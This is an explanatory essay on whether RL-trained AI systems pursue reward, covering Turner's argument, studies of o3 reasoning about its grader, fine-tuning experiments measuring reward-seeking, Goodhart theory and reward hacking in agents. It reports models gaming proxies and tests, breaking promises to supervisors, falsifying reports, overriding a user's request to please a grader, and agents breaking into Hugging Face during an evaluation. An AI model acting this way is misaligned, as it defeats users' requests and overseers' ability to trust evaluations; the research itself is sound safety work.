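Another objection is that training selects for agents that get a lot of reward. Turner pointed out that evolution selected for genetic fitness and did not produce animals that try to maximise it. Also, if an agent gets reward exactly when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, then selecting for reward selects just as strongly for reaching the goal and for reaching red things.

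Convergence theorems in RL prove that certain algorithms eventually learn an optimal policy for their reward function. Turner thought these theorems were irrelevant to real agents. If one applied to a person, the person's learning process would eventually make them seek out the most rewarding drug, even if it were on the other side of the world. The theorems require far more exploration than any real agent could do, since an agent that tried every possible action once would soon destroy itself.

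Turner qualified his argument in several ways. A note he added in 2023 limits the essay to policy gradients without planning, such as REINFORCE and PPO. He accepted that AIXI maximises reward, but knew of no real training method that leads towards it. He expected intelligent RL agents to have some weaker, secondary interest in reward, as many people do. He also allowed that training on a broad range of tasks, such as solving mazes and writing sonnets, might strengthen thinking about reward, because such thinking would help with every task, while maze-solving helps only with mazes. And he had not yet tried to analyse what happens when RL starts from a pretrained language model. The essay's main argument is therefore weakest for today's leading models, the case that matters most, because companies build them by training on a large body of text and then applying RL to many kinds of task.

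### One set of rewards, several goals

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Lauro Langosco and colleagues, 2022) described an agent that learned the wrong goal even though its reward was correct. The agent was rewarded for collecting a coin in a video game, and in training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. According to *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), it learned to run to the right and not to look for the coin. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, in which a system that behaved well in training competently pursues some other goal in a new situation.

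The training rewards could not have prevented this, because they fit several goals equally well. The table shows what three imaginary policies would do, assuming that the third always knows what brings reward.

| What guides the policy | Coin at the right end | Coin at the left end | Coin at the right end, reward for standing still |
|---|---|---|---|
| The coin | runs right | runs left | runs right |
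| The direction | runs right | runs right | runs right |
| Expected reward | runs right | runs left | stands still |

The coin was always at the right end during training, so a policy that only runs right, one that seeks coins and one that seeks reward all collect the same reward there. Moving the coin distinguishes the first policy from the other two, which both still go to the coin. To tell those two apart, someone has to change what brings reward and let the policy know.

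The example supports Turner's point about selection, because the agent pursued something that had merely accompanied reward. It does not show that reward itself is an unlikely goal. Which goal a network acquires, among those that fit its training, depends on what it can already represent, what it learns most easily and how varied that training is.

### Replies to Turner

The blue wall stops being a good comparison when training is varied. If the robot also works in green and yellow rooms, blue walls no longer predict reward. Coins predict reward in one game, and passing unit tests (small automatic checks of a program) predicts it in coding. But what the grader will accept predicts reward in every task, so no mixture of tasks will break that connection.

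The comparison with evolution has a similar weakness. Animals had no concept of genetic fitness for nearly all of their history, so selection could not have turned that concept into a motive. A language model, however, has already learned about exams, unit tests and reinforcement learning from text before it receives its first reward.

Other critics said the argument covers too little of the field. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a question posted on LessWrong in 2024, cites the writer gwern, who had argued against Turner that reward is the target for a broad range of RL algorithms. The clearest cases are systems that plan. If a game-playing program is rewarded for winning and searches for the moves most likely to win, it uses an estimate of reward to choose each move.

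Policy gradients could also produce a planner, even though the method does no planning. Suppose a network faces an unfamiliar game in every round of training and can see its score. Training will strengthen whatever works across all the games, including finding out what raises the score and then doing it. The resulting policy would plan for reward in Turner's own setting. This resembles Cohen's reason for expecting advanced agents to form hypotheses about where their reward comes from. But training might instead produce a collection of separate habits that does about as well.

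A reviewer commenting on Turner's essay thought it had corrected people who treat reward as an agent's goal by definition, but sympathized with the complaint that it went a bit too far. Turner has since replied to readers who thought that reward hacking by language models refuted his argument. He argues that a model that writes the expected answers into its code to pass a test has found an unintended solution to the task, which is different from pursuing reward for its own sake.

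### Reasoning about the grader in o3

Language models that write out their reasoning before answering provide some evidence on the dispute. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (March 2026), by Bronson Schoen of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, and Jenny Nitishinskaya of OpenAI, examines part of the RL used to train OpenAI's reasoning model o3. This part was meant to improve capabilities and came before any safety training. The paper borrows the term "metagaming" from tabletop games, where it means using knowledge from outside the game to choose a move. In a model, it means reasoning about grading or oversight that isn't part of the scenario in the prompt.

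Metagaming increased during this training on both alignment tests and hard engineering tasks. A narrower kind of reasoning, in which the model wrote that it might be in an alignment test, rose from 2% to 20.6% of samples on the alignment tests, although training had included no such tests. In a scenario that tempts the model to falsify records, metagaming rose steadily while the length of the reasoning stayed about the same, which suggests that the increase was not just a result of the model writing more and so mentioning everything more often.

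The increase also depended on the incentives in the scenario. In one test, reasoning about evaluation rose over training with a prompt in which a high score on a set of questions would block the model's deployment. It did not rise significantly in a second version, where a low score would block deployment, whereas a habit of mentioning tests would have increased it in both.

A model that reasons about a grader does not necessarily do what the grader rewards. In a test where the model could misreport its own survey answers to a safety board, the rate of misaligned actions ended close to where it began, even though the model's reasoning about oversight and reward increased. Schoen and Nitishinskaya also noticed that the model could be wrong about what a scenario rewarded, and that the rate of successful reward hacking stayed very low during training.

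Later alignment training had mixed effects. Between the end of this stretch of RL and the released o3, metagaming fell only from 62.1% to 58.3% on an impossible coding task and rose from 23.5% to 54.5% on the test with blocked deployment. In the record-falsification scenario, it fell from 54.9% to 2.7%, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya could not yet tell whether the model in that last scenario had acquired better motives or had stopped writing the old ones down. Metagaming was rare in ordinary use, where they confirmed it in about 0.03% of a sample of ChatGPT's replies.

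### Two copies with opposite beliefs

A model may act on a belief about its grader without writing it down, and its written reasoning often doesn't match what it then does. Researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI therefore changed the belief and measured the behaviour, which in effect fills in the last column of the coin table. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls a model reward-seeking to the extent that it has some internal notion of its grader and acts on its beliefs about what will earn that grader's approval. The grader may be a scoring program in training, a test, or a monitor in ordinary use. This standard is looser than Turner's, because a reward-seeker in this sense need not prefer reward to a finished task. It also includes both models that please the grader for its own sake and models that do so to protect some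 other aim.

A prompt is an unreliable way to tell a model what the grader rewards, because a capable model may treat the statement as a trick. When the grader's coding preferences in a prompt conflicted with the user's, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 treated the conflict as a test and followed the user. Højmark and colleagues instead fine-tuned models (trained them a little further) on invented articles, memos and papers written as though some claim were true, using about 4,600 documents for each claim. The documents described what people or graders prefer but never how an AI responds, so that the model would have no behaviour to copy.

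Teaching a model a single new belief would still leave it unclear whether the model pursues reward. A model that learns that the grader rewards single quotation marks in code might assume that users like them too, and use them to please users. In early trials, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law favoured a certain coding style, inferred that the leadership must support EU law, and adopted the style.

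So the team made two copies of each model. For one copy, the documents said that the grader rewards single quotes and the leadership wants double quotes. For the other copy, they said the reverse. The measure is

grader gap = (rate of single quotes in the first copy) − (rate of single quotes in the second copy)

If the first copy uses single quotes in 70% of its programs and the second in 30%, the gap is 40 points in the grader's favour. The gap would be negative for a model that sided with the leadership and near zero for one that ignored both. The team repeated the comparison with two other choices of coding style, and with users and an invented EU law in place of the leadership. To average across tasks, they converted the rates to log-odds, a scale on which the same percentage-point change counts for more near 0% or 100%.

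To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one the users and one the leadership. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right party each time. On three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader, which Højmark and colleagues attribute to weak training. The gap had moved towards the users on all four sets, so a change in the gap seems to be safer evidence than its sign.

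They then tested four checkpoints of o3, copies saved at successive points in the same capabilities training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the gap in the grader's favour grew from the earliest checkpoint to the latest, whichever party the documents set against it. The gaps between the other parties changed comparatively little. If later checkpoints had only become better at following any authority in the documents, those gaps should also have grown.

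Another experiment tested honesty, since the choice of quotation marks is harmless. The model had to promise a supervisor never to use a particular file-editing tool, then found that it could not finish its task without the tool. One copy had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task by any means while the leadership wants honesty, and the other had learned the reverse. The table gives the share of about 300 runs in which each copy broke its promise.

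| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in RL | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in RL | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint broke its promise about 87% of the time even before fine-tuning, so that rate did not come from teaching an honest model to lie. Its behaviour changed when it learned that the grader rewards honesty. In that condition the documents described the leadership as demanding a finished task, so the model kept its promises against the supposed wishes of its developers. Its honesty and its dishonesty depended equally on the grader. A second scenario, in which the model must falsify regulatory reports to succeed, gave the same pattern, with a small difference between conditions early in training and a large one late.

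The last experiment tested two open models, gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5, that had learned to cheat. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had used RL to train them on coding tasks that they could pass by tampering with the tests. This training raised the average gap in the grader's favour from 33 to 86 points in gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 points in Kimi K2.5. Both results cover one choice of coding style on short tasks. The documents in the experiment contained nothing about cheating on tests. Learning to cheat had apparently made gpt-oss-120b more responsive to the grader even in harmless matters of style.

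### How far the measurement can be trusted

Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as a property of a model on a particular kind of task, and their results vary considerably between tasks. On short programming tasks and the broken-promise scenario, the gap between the grader and every opposing party almost certainly grew over training. On coding tasks that included an ethical dilemma, they estimated only a 17% probability that the gap between the grader and users had grown, and they don't know why. The trend comes from a single training run of one family of models, and most of the tasks were short.

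The late checkpoint also mentioned the content of the documents in its reasoning more often than the early one did, so it might have followed the grader more because it remembered more. The team repeated the analysis using only samples whose reasoning recalled the documents correctly, and the rise remained on average. But on the ten sets of tasks they had added to their original four, at most 1.1% of the early checkpoint's samples qualified, which makes this a weak check. The rise might also have occurred because a model with more coding experience connects code with graders more readily than with users or executives. The team proposed to test this by setting the grader against Python's official style guide, but had not done so.

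A null result would also be hard to interpret. The team had to revise the documents and the training recipe many times before the method worked reliably, so a small gap in a new model might mean only that the recipe didn't suit that model. In the discussion under the team's LessWrong post, *Measuring reward seeking via contrastive belief updates*, one of the researchers also said that training on fake documents might not work on more capable models, because they would more easily spot false information.

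The most detailed outside criticism in that discussion came from a reader who admitted to having mostly skimmed the paper. The reader observed that the team had studied only behaviour and not looked for a representation of the grader inside the models. The reader also thought it odd for OpenAI's leadership to have a strict policy on quotation marks. An implausible leadership could inflate the gap at every checkpoint, but it does less to explain why the gap grew. All the checkpoints read the same kind of documents, and when the team asked an early and a late checkpoint to rate how realistic the documents were, the ratings fell by similar amounts for all parties. The reader also suspected that safety training would make a model give the leadership more weight. This objection is harder to dismiss, because the o3 checkpoints had received no safety training, but the unmodified gpt-oss-120b, which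 the reader described as safety-trained, also leaned towards the grader.

The same reader quoted Anthropic's findings from looking for internal signs of this in Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The researchers found signs that the model expected grading even when it did not mention it. Most of the time these seemed to reflect "a passive belief that the model will be graded". Suppressing the signs lowered rewards, but mainly affected style and presentation. So a model's representation of the grader can influence its behaviour without satisfying the grader being its main purpose, which is close to the secondary interest in reward that Turner expected.

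### What RL training predicts

The broken-promise experiment could not reveal a reward optimiser in Turner's sense, because breaking the promise served both the task and the supposed grader. In another test, the two conflicted. A user asked for an odd number, data in the prompt described a grader that rewards even numbers, and a late o3 checkpoint gave an even number. Højmark and colleagues picked that example by hand. Across their tests aimed at reward-seeking, two o3 checkpoints took actions directed at the grader in 39% to 42% of samples, which falls short of the reliable preference that Turner's definition requires. Turner's claim about the primary goals of trained agents therefore remains unsettled. His stronger statement, that any reasoning from the premise of reward optimisation is suspect until somebody supports it, now needs qualifying for language models, because in at least one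 large training run the model's beliefs about the grader increasingly influenced what it did.

Signs of the same influence have appeared outside such experiments. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers.

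A model interested in its scorer could have any of several underlying goals. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) argues that a desire for reward is one of several similar motives, that some of the others are at least as plausible, and that these motives carry different risks. Redwood's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes the way current models chase scores as "still somewhat incoherent", though increasingly like a motive centred on doing well in training and tests. The differences between these motives would matter most once grading stopped. A model that wants approval for its own sake might then have nothing to aim at, while a model that had sought approval to protect some other goal could begin to pursue that goal openly. In *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking*, Højmark's team lists the question of whether reward-seeking makes a model harder to align as unsolved,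 and considers the case for worry strongest for a model that pleases its overseers now to achieve something later.

RL will therefore strengthen any tendency a system has to track its grader if doing so earns a higher score. This will happen more readily if the system already knows what graders are and meets them in many kinds of task, so good behaviour under grading is weaker evidence about behaviour without it. The training method does not determine how strong the tendency becomes, which other motives compete with it, or how often the system would choose its reward over its work.

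## Optimising an imperfect measure of what people want

Training pushes a system's behaviour towards whatever the grader measures, even if the system has no concept of a grader. That measure is usually only a proxy for what the designers want. This design class includes any system that someone optimises hard for a proxy, whatever its architecture.

The usual name for what goes wrong is Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart's 1975 work on British monetary policy. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the common wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." In one well-known case, a program playing a boat-racing game went round in circles collecting power-ups instead of following the course. The law also applies outside AI. Some universities have turned away their best-qualified applicants to look more selective.

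We can't tell from the adage how much harm to expect, and in the simplest case there is none. Suppose the proxy equals the true value plus independent noise, and the true value and the noise are normally distributed with the same variance. An option that scores 2 points above average on the proxy then has an expected true value 1 point above average. The proxy overstates how good high-scoring options are, but options with higher scores are still better on average. More optimisation makes things worse only if the proxy is wrong in some other way.

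### When a better score can mean a worse policy

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when optimising a proxy could do any harm at all. Let J₁(π) be the expected total of true reward under policy π, and J₂(π) the expected total of proxy reward. The two reward functions are hackable if the available policies include a pair, π and π′, for which

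J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

In other words, π scores higher on the proxy although π′ is really better.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. If the proxy counts only the attic, the pair is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores 1 and cleaning the other two rooms scores 0, although the owner values the other two more. If the proxy counts the attic and the bedroom, and the robot either always or never cleans each room, the pair is unhackable, because the proxy never ranks two of the eight possible sets of rooms in the opposite order to the owner.

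This safety disappears once the robot can act at random. Suppose it cleans the attic every day and has a one-in-ten chance of also cleaning the bedroom. On average it scores 1.1 on the proxy, and its work is worth 1.1 to the owner. Cleaning the attic and the kitchen every day scores only 1 but is worth 2, so the worse policy scores higher on the proxy.

Skalse and colleagues proved that, over all stochastic policies (those that may choose actions at random), two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank every policy identically or one of them gives every policy the same value. The proof uses the fact that expected reward is a weighted sum of how often a policy takes each action in each state. Because a stochastic policy can mix actions in any proportion, those frequencies can be adjusted slightly in many directions. Outside these two cases, some small adjustment will raise expected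 reward under one function and lower it under the other.

The theorem holds for any environment with a finite number of states and actions, even if we consider only policies that score close to the maximum on the proxy. If the policies are limited to a finite list, some imperfect but unhackable proxy always exists, but the designers still have to find it. For example, if cleaning the attic, bedroom and kitchen is worth 1, 1.5 and 3, a proxy that counts the rooms equally fails, because cleaning the attic and bedroom scores higher than cleaning the kitchen alone but is worth less.

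The theorem covers nearly every proxy because its conclusion is weak. Skalse and colleagues warn that "hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking", since training may never reach the policies that raise the proxy reward while lowering the true one. For example, a policy that solved climate change but left the dishes dirty would make a dishwashing reward hackable, but a dishwashing robot would not find that policy. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls this standard clearly too restrictive. It argues that a good definition should separate reasonable proxies from unrelated reward functions and specify how low the true reward must fall to count as hacking.

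### What happens to the things a proxy leaves out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) makes more assumptions in order to predict an actual loss. In its model, a person values several attributes of the world, resources are limited, and a robot pursues an objective that includes only some of those attributes. The robot keeps improving its score until it is as close to the maximum as it can get.

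Suppose a person has 100 units of resources to divide between two goods, a and b, and the true value to them is √a + √b. An even split gives the highest value, about 14.1. A robot whose proxy includes only a will put all 100 units into a, which gives a value of 10. If the robot started with 10 units in a and 90 in b, the value would rise from 12.6 to 14.1 before falling to 10, so the person would have reason to be pleased with the early results.

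How much the person can lose depends on the shape of the value function. The table compares square roots with natural logarithms as the robot takes resources from b.

| Units left for b | √a + √b | log a + log b |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 14.1 | 7.8 |
| 1 | 10.9 | 4.6 |
| 0.01 | 10.1 | 0.0 |
| 0.0001 | 10.0 | −4.6 |

With square roots, the person loses at most 4.1. With logarithms, the loss has no limit, which makes them suitable for modelling a good that people can't do without. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell open their paper with the story of King Midas, who starved after he wished for everything he touched to turn to gold.

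They proved that if the robot's optimisation settles at some state, every attribute missing from its objective will be at its minimum there, because otherwise the robot could trade what remained for a higher score. That state may or may not be bad. They also proved that the loss has no limit under two conditions. Roughly, pushing the world far enough in any direction must make it either impossible or bad, and at least one missing attribute must be able to fall far enough. Diminishing returns on every attribute, along with some technical assumptions, satisfy the first condition. The square-root example fails the second, because having none of b is disappointing but not disastrous. If the value were a + b, the robot could spend everything on a and the person would lose nothing.

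The conditions also suggest remedies. Designers could forbid the robot to change anything its objective doesn't mention, but they would need a way to identify the things they had left out. Alternatively, the person could keep updating the proxy. In the example, they would tell the robot at short intervals to increase whichever good was scarcer, which would move it towards the even split. This guarantees improvement only if the robot wastes nothing, changes the world slowly compared with how fast the person reacts, and accepts the new instructions. An agent that protects its present reward function would not accept them.

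A proxy can also fail by rewarding something it shouldn't. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) considers an agent that can stay at an instrumental goal, something useful only as a means to a final goal. Suppose that reaching the final goal gives a reward of 100 and is followed by 999 steps with no reward, an average of about 0.1 a step. If the proxy mistakenly gives a reward of 5 for each step spent at the instrumental goal, the agent will never leave, because staying gives a higher average reward.

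### From disappointing to catastrophic

A policy can fall short of the best one and still do a lot of good. In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) point out that theorems about faulty objectives often measure performance against the best possible, which doesn't distinguish a mediocre result from a ruinous one. They propose two other reference points: the value the world would have had with no AI, and the value of a course of events that has nothing to do with human preferences. If those values are 100 and 0, a robot that breaks a vase might leave the world at 99.9, while one that undoes most of what people have built up might leave it at 10.

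In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), the same three researchers try to show when maximising a proxy leads to catastrophe. They accept that most known examples of reward hacking are benign. They model an agent that knows its environment and maximises a fixed proxy that depends only on outcomes. An untrained humanoid robot would fall over and lie there, useless but safe, whereas a superintelligent one maximising an arbitrary reward function might make the world uninhabitable. They state conditions under which almost any fixed proxy of this kind leads to catastrophe, unless the designers supply an impractically large amount of information about what they want. Under the same conditions, limiting the agent's capability by the right amount avoids catastrophe and produces valuable results.

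Marklund and colleagues say their results apply to any objective that today's industrial methods produce, including reward models learned from human choices. Even if that is true of the objectives, the results may not apply to the systems trained on them, because their model assumes an agent that maximises the proxy, and training on a proxy may not produce such an agent. The theorem also assumes that nearly all the outcomes the agent can reach are close to worthless, and that nobody corrects the objective along the way.

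### How far developers can push a proxy

Gao and colleagues measured the effect in language models. Developers often train a reward model to predict which of two answers people will prefer, and then optimise a language model for the predicted preference. Collecting enough human judgements to check the results would have cost too much, so the team used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on the gold model's choices. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and tracked how the gold model scored its answers.

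They expressed the amount of optimisation as d, the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the model's answers have moved from those it gave at the start. One method was best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The gold score then followed

R(d) = d × (α − β × d)

where α and β depend on the proxy model. With α at 1 and β at 0.2, for example, the gold score peaks at 1.25 when d is 2.5 and is back to zero when d is 5. For RL, log d replaces the d inside the brackets. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it went on to predict the results up to 60,000. Few claims about a design class have passed a test like that.

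Larger proxy models and more data gave better gold scores. A larger language model did not overoptimise sooner. Models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their highest gold scores after moving almost the same distance from their starting models, which counts against the idea that a more capable system will exploit its proxy earlier. However, neither model had to plan beyond a single reply. Penalising movement away from the starting model had much the same effect on the gold score as stopping early.

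Those experiments used GPT-3-era models, but later work has found the same pattern. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the RL formula also fits methods that learn from preferences without training a separate reward model. A survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), reports overoptimisation in all the main ways of using preference data. It also reports that retraining the reward model on fresh human feedback slows overoptimisation, but that each round gains less. Updating the proxy therefore helps in practice, but without the guarantee it has in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model.

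The most precise recent result concerns how much data a given amount of optimisation requires. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived the rule that the attainable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy and K is the KL divergence that developers allow. If K is much smaller than log M, they leave improvements unused. If it is much larger, they risk overoptimising. The proof treats answers as independent draws from a normal distribution, and nobody chooses among real answers that way, so the team also tested the rule. A reward model with 70 billion parameters supplied between 600 and 300,000 comparisons to proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion.

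The peak gold score closely followed √log M, where M is the number of comparisons. For the smallest proxy, √log M explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 57.1% for a straight line. Log M did almost as well, at 99.0%. Going by √log M alone, 500 times as many comparisons would raise the attainable gain by only about 40%. Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted answers a model had already written. They have not yet tested the rule with human judges or by training a policy.

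### Language models in the safety gridworlds

An agent that acts over many steps has more ways to exploit a proxy than a model that writes one reply. In June 2026, Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, adapted the AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of nine small test environments from 2017, for agents that read and write text. In five of the environments, the reward that the agent observes differs from a hidden score for what the designers wanted. Three of these show the range:

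- In Boat Race, the agent earns reward for crossing arrow tiles in the right direction, while the hidden score depends on completing laps.
- In Absent Supervisor, a short cut brings a penalty only when a supervisor is present, but always lowers the hidden score.
- In Tomato Watering, the agent can use a bucket to make every plant look watered, which is a form of input tampering.

Four models were first tested without any training on the task. Each played 100 episodes of at most 50 steps. The prompt gave the grid, the agent's identity and the possible actions, but not the aim or the reward rules. The table shows average scores for GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-235B-Thinking, which reasons at length before it acts.

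| Environment | GPT-5-mini, observed | GPT-5-mini, hidden | Qwen3 Thinking, observed | Qwen3 Thinking, hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absent Supervisor | 28.1 | 13.4 | 25.8 | 12.3 |
| Tomato Watering | 13.3 | 3.4 | 7.8 | 3.8 |
| Boat Race | 9.4 | 12.7 | 24.1 | 48.4 |

In Boat Race, GPT-5-mini got stuck stepping on and off a single arrow tile, even after writing that it was going back and forth, whereas Qwen3 Thinking completed laps.

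Çağatan and Zhao interpret the gaps between observed and hidden scores as models gaming the specification. The evidence doesn't establish this for Absent Supervisor. All four models preferred the short cut whether or not the supervisor was there, so they weren't exploiting its absence. Nobody had told them that the short cut was forbidden, either. A good hidden score can also mislead. In a test of whether agents avoid being switched off, Qwen3 Thinking scored an excellent 41.3 because it mistook the switch-off tile for an object to collect and moved straight onto it.

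The training experiments are better evidence, because they show what optimisation changed. Çağatan and Zhao applied RL to four Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. Before training, all four scored near the bottom in every environment tested, with no comparable gap between observed reward and hidden score. After training in Absent Supervisor, the 14-billion-parameter model reached about 40 on observed reward and 25 on the hidden score, so what the designers cared about improved, but by less than the observed reward. In Boat Race, the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models earned about 22 in observed reward by going back and forth, and their hidden score ended near zero.

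Çağatan and Zhao blame a failure of exploration, saying the models find an easy source of reward and never try a full lap. Their table suggests another cause. Qwen3 Thinking received an observed reward of only 24.1 for laps, hardly more than the 22 for going back and forth, so training would have done almost nothing to favour laps even if a model had tried them. The proxy failed to distinguish good behaviour from bad, which is a different fault from one that gets worse as optimisation increases. Finer feedback on individual steps, prompts that encouraged exploration, a longer record of past moves and a bonus for varied output all failed to fix the problems they were meant to address.

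### The record of the evil genie

In Alexander's third example, the proxy was a verbal order that a machine took literally. His post on Slate Star Codex called this the "Evil Genie Effect" and applied it to Isaac Asimov's First Law of Robotics, which forbids a robot to harm people or to let them come to harm through inaction. Taken literally, the law would require the robot to take over the government and ban cigarettes. Alexander thought nobody could word such an order precisely enough for a robot that wasn't already willing to do what people meant.

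This has been a poor forecast of how AI would understand orders. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) tried a scenario from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which a superintelligent system told to cure cancer quickly gives everyone tumours so that it can run more trials. Thorstad asked GPT-4o to imagine that it was superintelligent and that its only goal was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. It listed sensible strategies. When he asked whether it would infect everybody with tumours, it refused and replied that its goal was to save lives and end suffering. He argues that when systems understand language and morality this well, designers will not have to reduce their goals to a crude formula, and the systems will be much less prone to exploit a badly worded goal.

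The exchange shows that GPT-4o could interpret the order correctly. It is poor evidence of what a system would do with the power to run the trials, because GPT-4o only had to describe what it would do, and the second question made the right answer obvious. Çağatan and Zhao's experiment was a small test of behaviour. When they told the Qwen3 model without extended reasoning to complete laps in Boat Race, its hidden score rose from −9.1 to 22.0, a large improvement but still less than half of what Qwen3 Thinking had scored with no instructions. The remaining gap may be due more to a lack of skill than to the model failing to follow the instruction.

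A model can also understand an intention without having been trained to serve it. The late o3 checkpoint that gave an even number to a user who had asked for an odd one probably understood the request. If cheating scores higher, training will strengthen it, even in a network that could explain exactly why its designers would object. The literal interpretation that Alexander expected from the machine occurs in its training instead.

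Alexander granted that understanding what people mean would not be enough, and thought developers would have to program the willingness to act on it into an AI "from the ground up". He also saw that people often don't know what they mean, for example when they want both safety and freedom, and an AI can't resolve that by reading their intentions more skilfully if they haven't resolved it themselves. Developers have since found that they can train a good deal of the willingness to act on people's intentions into a model without programming it directly, largely by using human ratings and learned reward models. These are also proxies, and optimising for them too hard can produce a model that seems more willing than it is.

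## Agents that decide by expected utility: tiny probabilities and predicted choices

An agent can have exactly the goals its designers intended and still choose badly if the way it turns beliefs and values into choices is flawed. A more intelligent expected utility maximiser would estimate probabilities better, but it would still weigh outcomes by those probabilities in the same way. This can lead to bad choices when an outcome is extremely valuable and extremely unlikely, or when somebody has predicted what the agent will choose.

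### Pascal's mugging

Pascal's Wager, the basis of Alexander's second example, depends on an infinite reward or punishment. Yudkowsky argued in *Pascal's Mugging* (2007) that a large finite one is enough. In his example, a stranger asks for five dollars and threatens, if refused, to use magic powers to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people. One arrow means ordinary exponentiation, so 3↑3 is 27. Two arrows repeat the exponentiation, so 3↑↑3 is 3^27, or about 7.6 trillion. 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of threes about 7.6 trillion layers high, and 3↑↑↑↑3 is far larger still.

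If paying costs the agent 5 units of utility and brings a benefit of V units with probability p, paying is worthwhile whenever

p × V > 5

If p is one in a million, the agent will pay for any promise above 5 million units. The mugger chooses V, so the agent is safe only if p falls fast enough as V rises. An agent that believes a promise of V units with probability 1/V never pays, because its expected benefit is always 1 unit. An agent that believes it with probability 1/√V has an expected benefit of √V, so it will pay for any promise above 25 units.

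Yudkowsky worried that p falls far too slowly under a simplicity prior like AIXI's, because a short program can specify 3↑↑↑↑3. Suppose each extra arrow takes 10 more bits to describe. Each bit halves the probability, so going from two arrows to three divides it by about 1,000, while the number rises from 7.6 trillion to one too long to write down.

Bostrom (2009) turned the problem into a dialogue in *Pascal's mugging*. His Pascal has an unbounded utility function and values every extra day of happy life equally. At first he refuses to hand over his wallet. He gives the mugger a 1-in-1,000 chance of coming back with ten times its contents, but a much lower chance of coming back with 2,000 times as much, because he doubts that the mugger has the money. The mugger then claims magical powers and asks how likely he is to have them and keep any promise, however generous. After Pascal answers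 one in 10 quadrillion, the mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion extra happy days for the wallet. The expected benefit is 100 happy days and Pascal values the wallet at one, so he hands the wallet over. He was vulnerable because he had given a single probability for every possible promise, instead of giving larger promises lower probabilities as he did earlier.

One reader who commented on Yudkowsky's post asked why paying should make the deaths less likely rather than more likely. The threat would make no difference to the decision if the two possibilities balanced, but they would have to balance almost perfectly, because even a minute difference in probability, multiplied by 3↑↑↑↑3, outweighs everything else. Another reader pointed out that other people would hear about anyone who gave in to such threats. An expected utility maximiser could take that into account, but the money lost to many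 muggings would still be tiny compared with the number of deaths threatened. *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* gives a version in which the mugger needs no magic, only plausible facts about the long-term future and the minute chance that an everyday action will affect it.

Yudkowsky would not have paid the mugger, though he couldn't say what principle he was relying on. A person can dismiss the mugger, but an AI that decides by expected utility would do so only if something in its design made it.

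### A sum with no answer

De Blanc (2007), in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, proved that an agent can get into difficulty without meeting a mugger. His theorem makes three assumptions:

- The agent's hypotheses include every computable function that fits what it has observed so far.
- Each of those functions has a positive probability, and a program could calculate a minimum for each probability.
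- The agent's utility is unbounded, and its size is always at least that of some unbounded function that a program could calculate.

Under these assumptions, the expected utility of any action the agent has not yet tried is an infinite sum that does not converge.

The proof defines B(n) as the largest output that any of the first n programs in an ordered list of all programs would give for the action in question, leaving out programs that never finish. B is greater than any given computable function at infinitely many values of n. The utility needed to offset each minimum probability is computable, so B exceeds it infinitely often. De Blanc uses this to construct infinitely many hypotheses that fit everything the agent has seen and for which probability times utility is at least 1 in absolute value. A sum with infinitely many such terms can't converge.

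De Blanc's agent can't compare untried actions, whereas Pascal, in the mugging, could compare his two options and handed over his wallet as a result. A real program would have to stop the sum at some point, and its choices might depend on where it stopped.

In *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (2009), de Blanc extended the result to agents that choose policies for a long series of interactions. This version assumes the agent's utility depends only on what it perceives. De Blanc called this perhaps the most philosophically questionable assumption in the paper, because it is like caring about your perception of your family instead of your family. Hibbard's agents don't satisfy this assumption because their utility depends on a model of the world, although de Blanc thought the argument might extend to some other utility functions.

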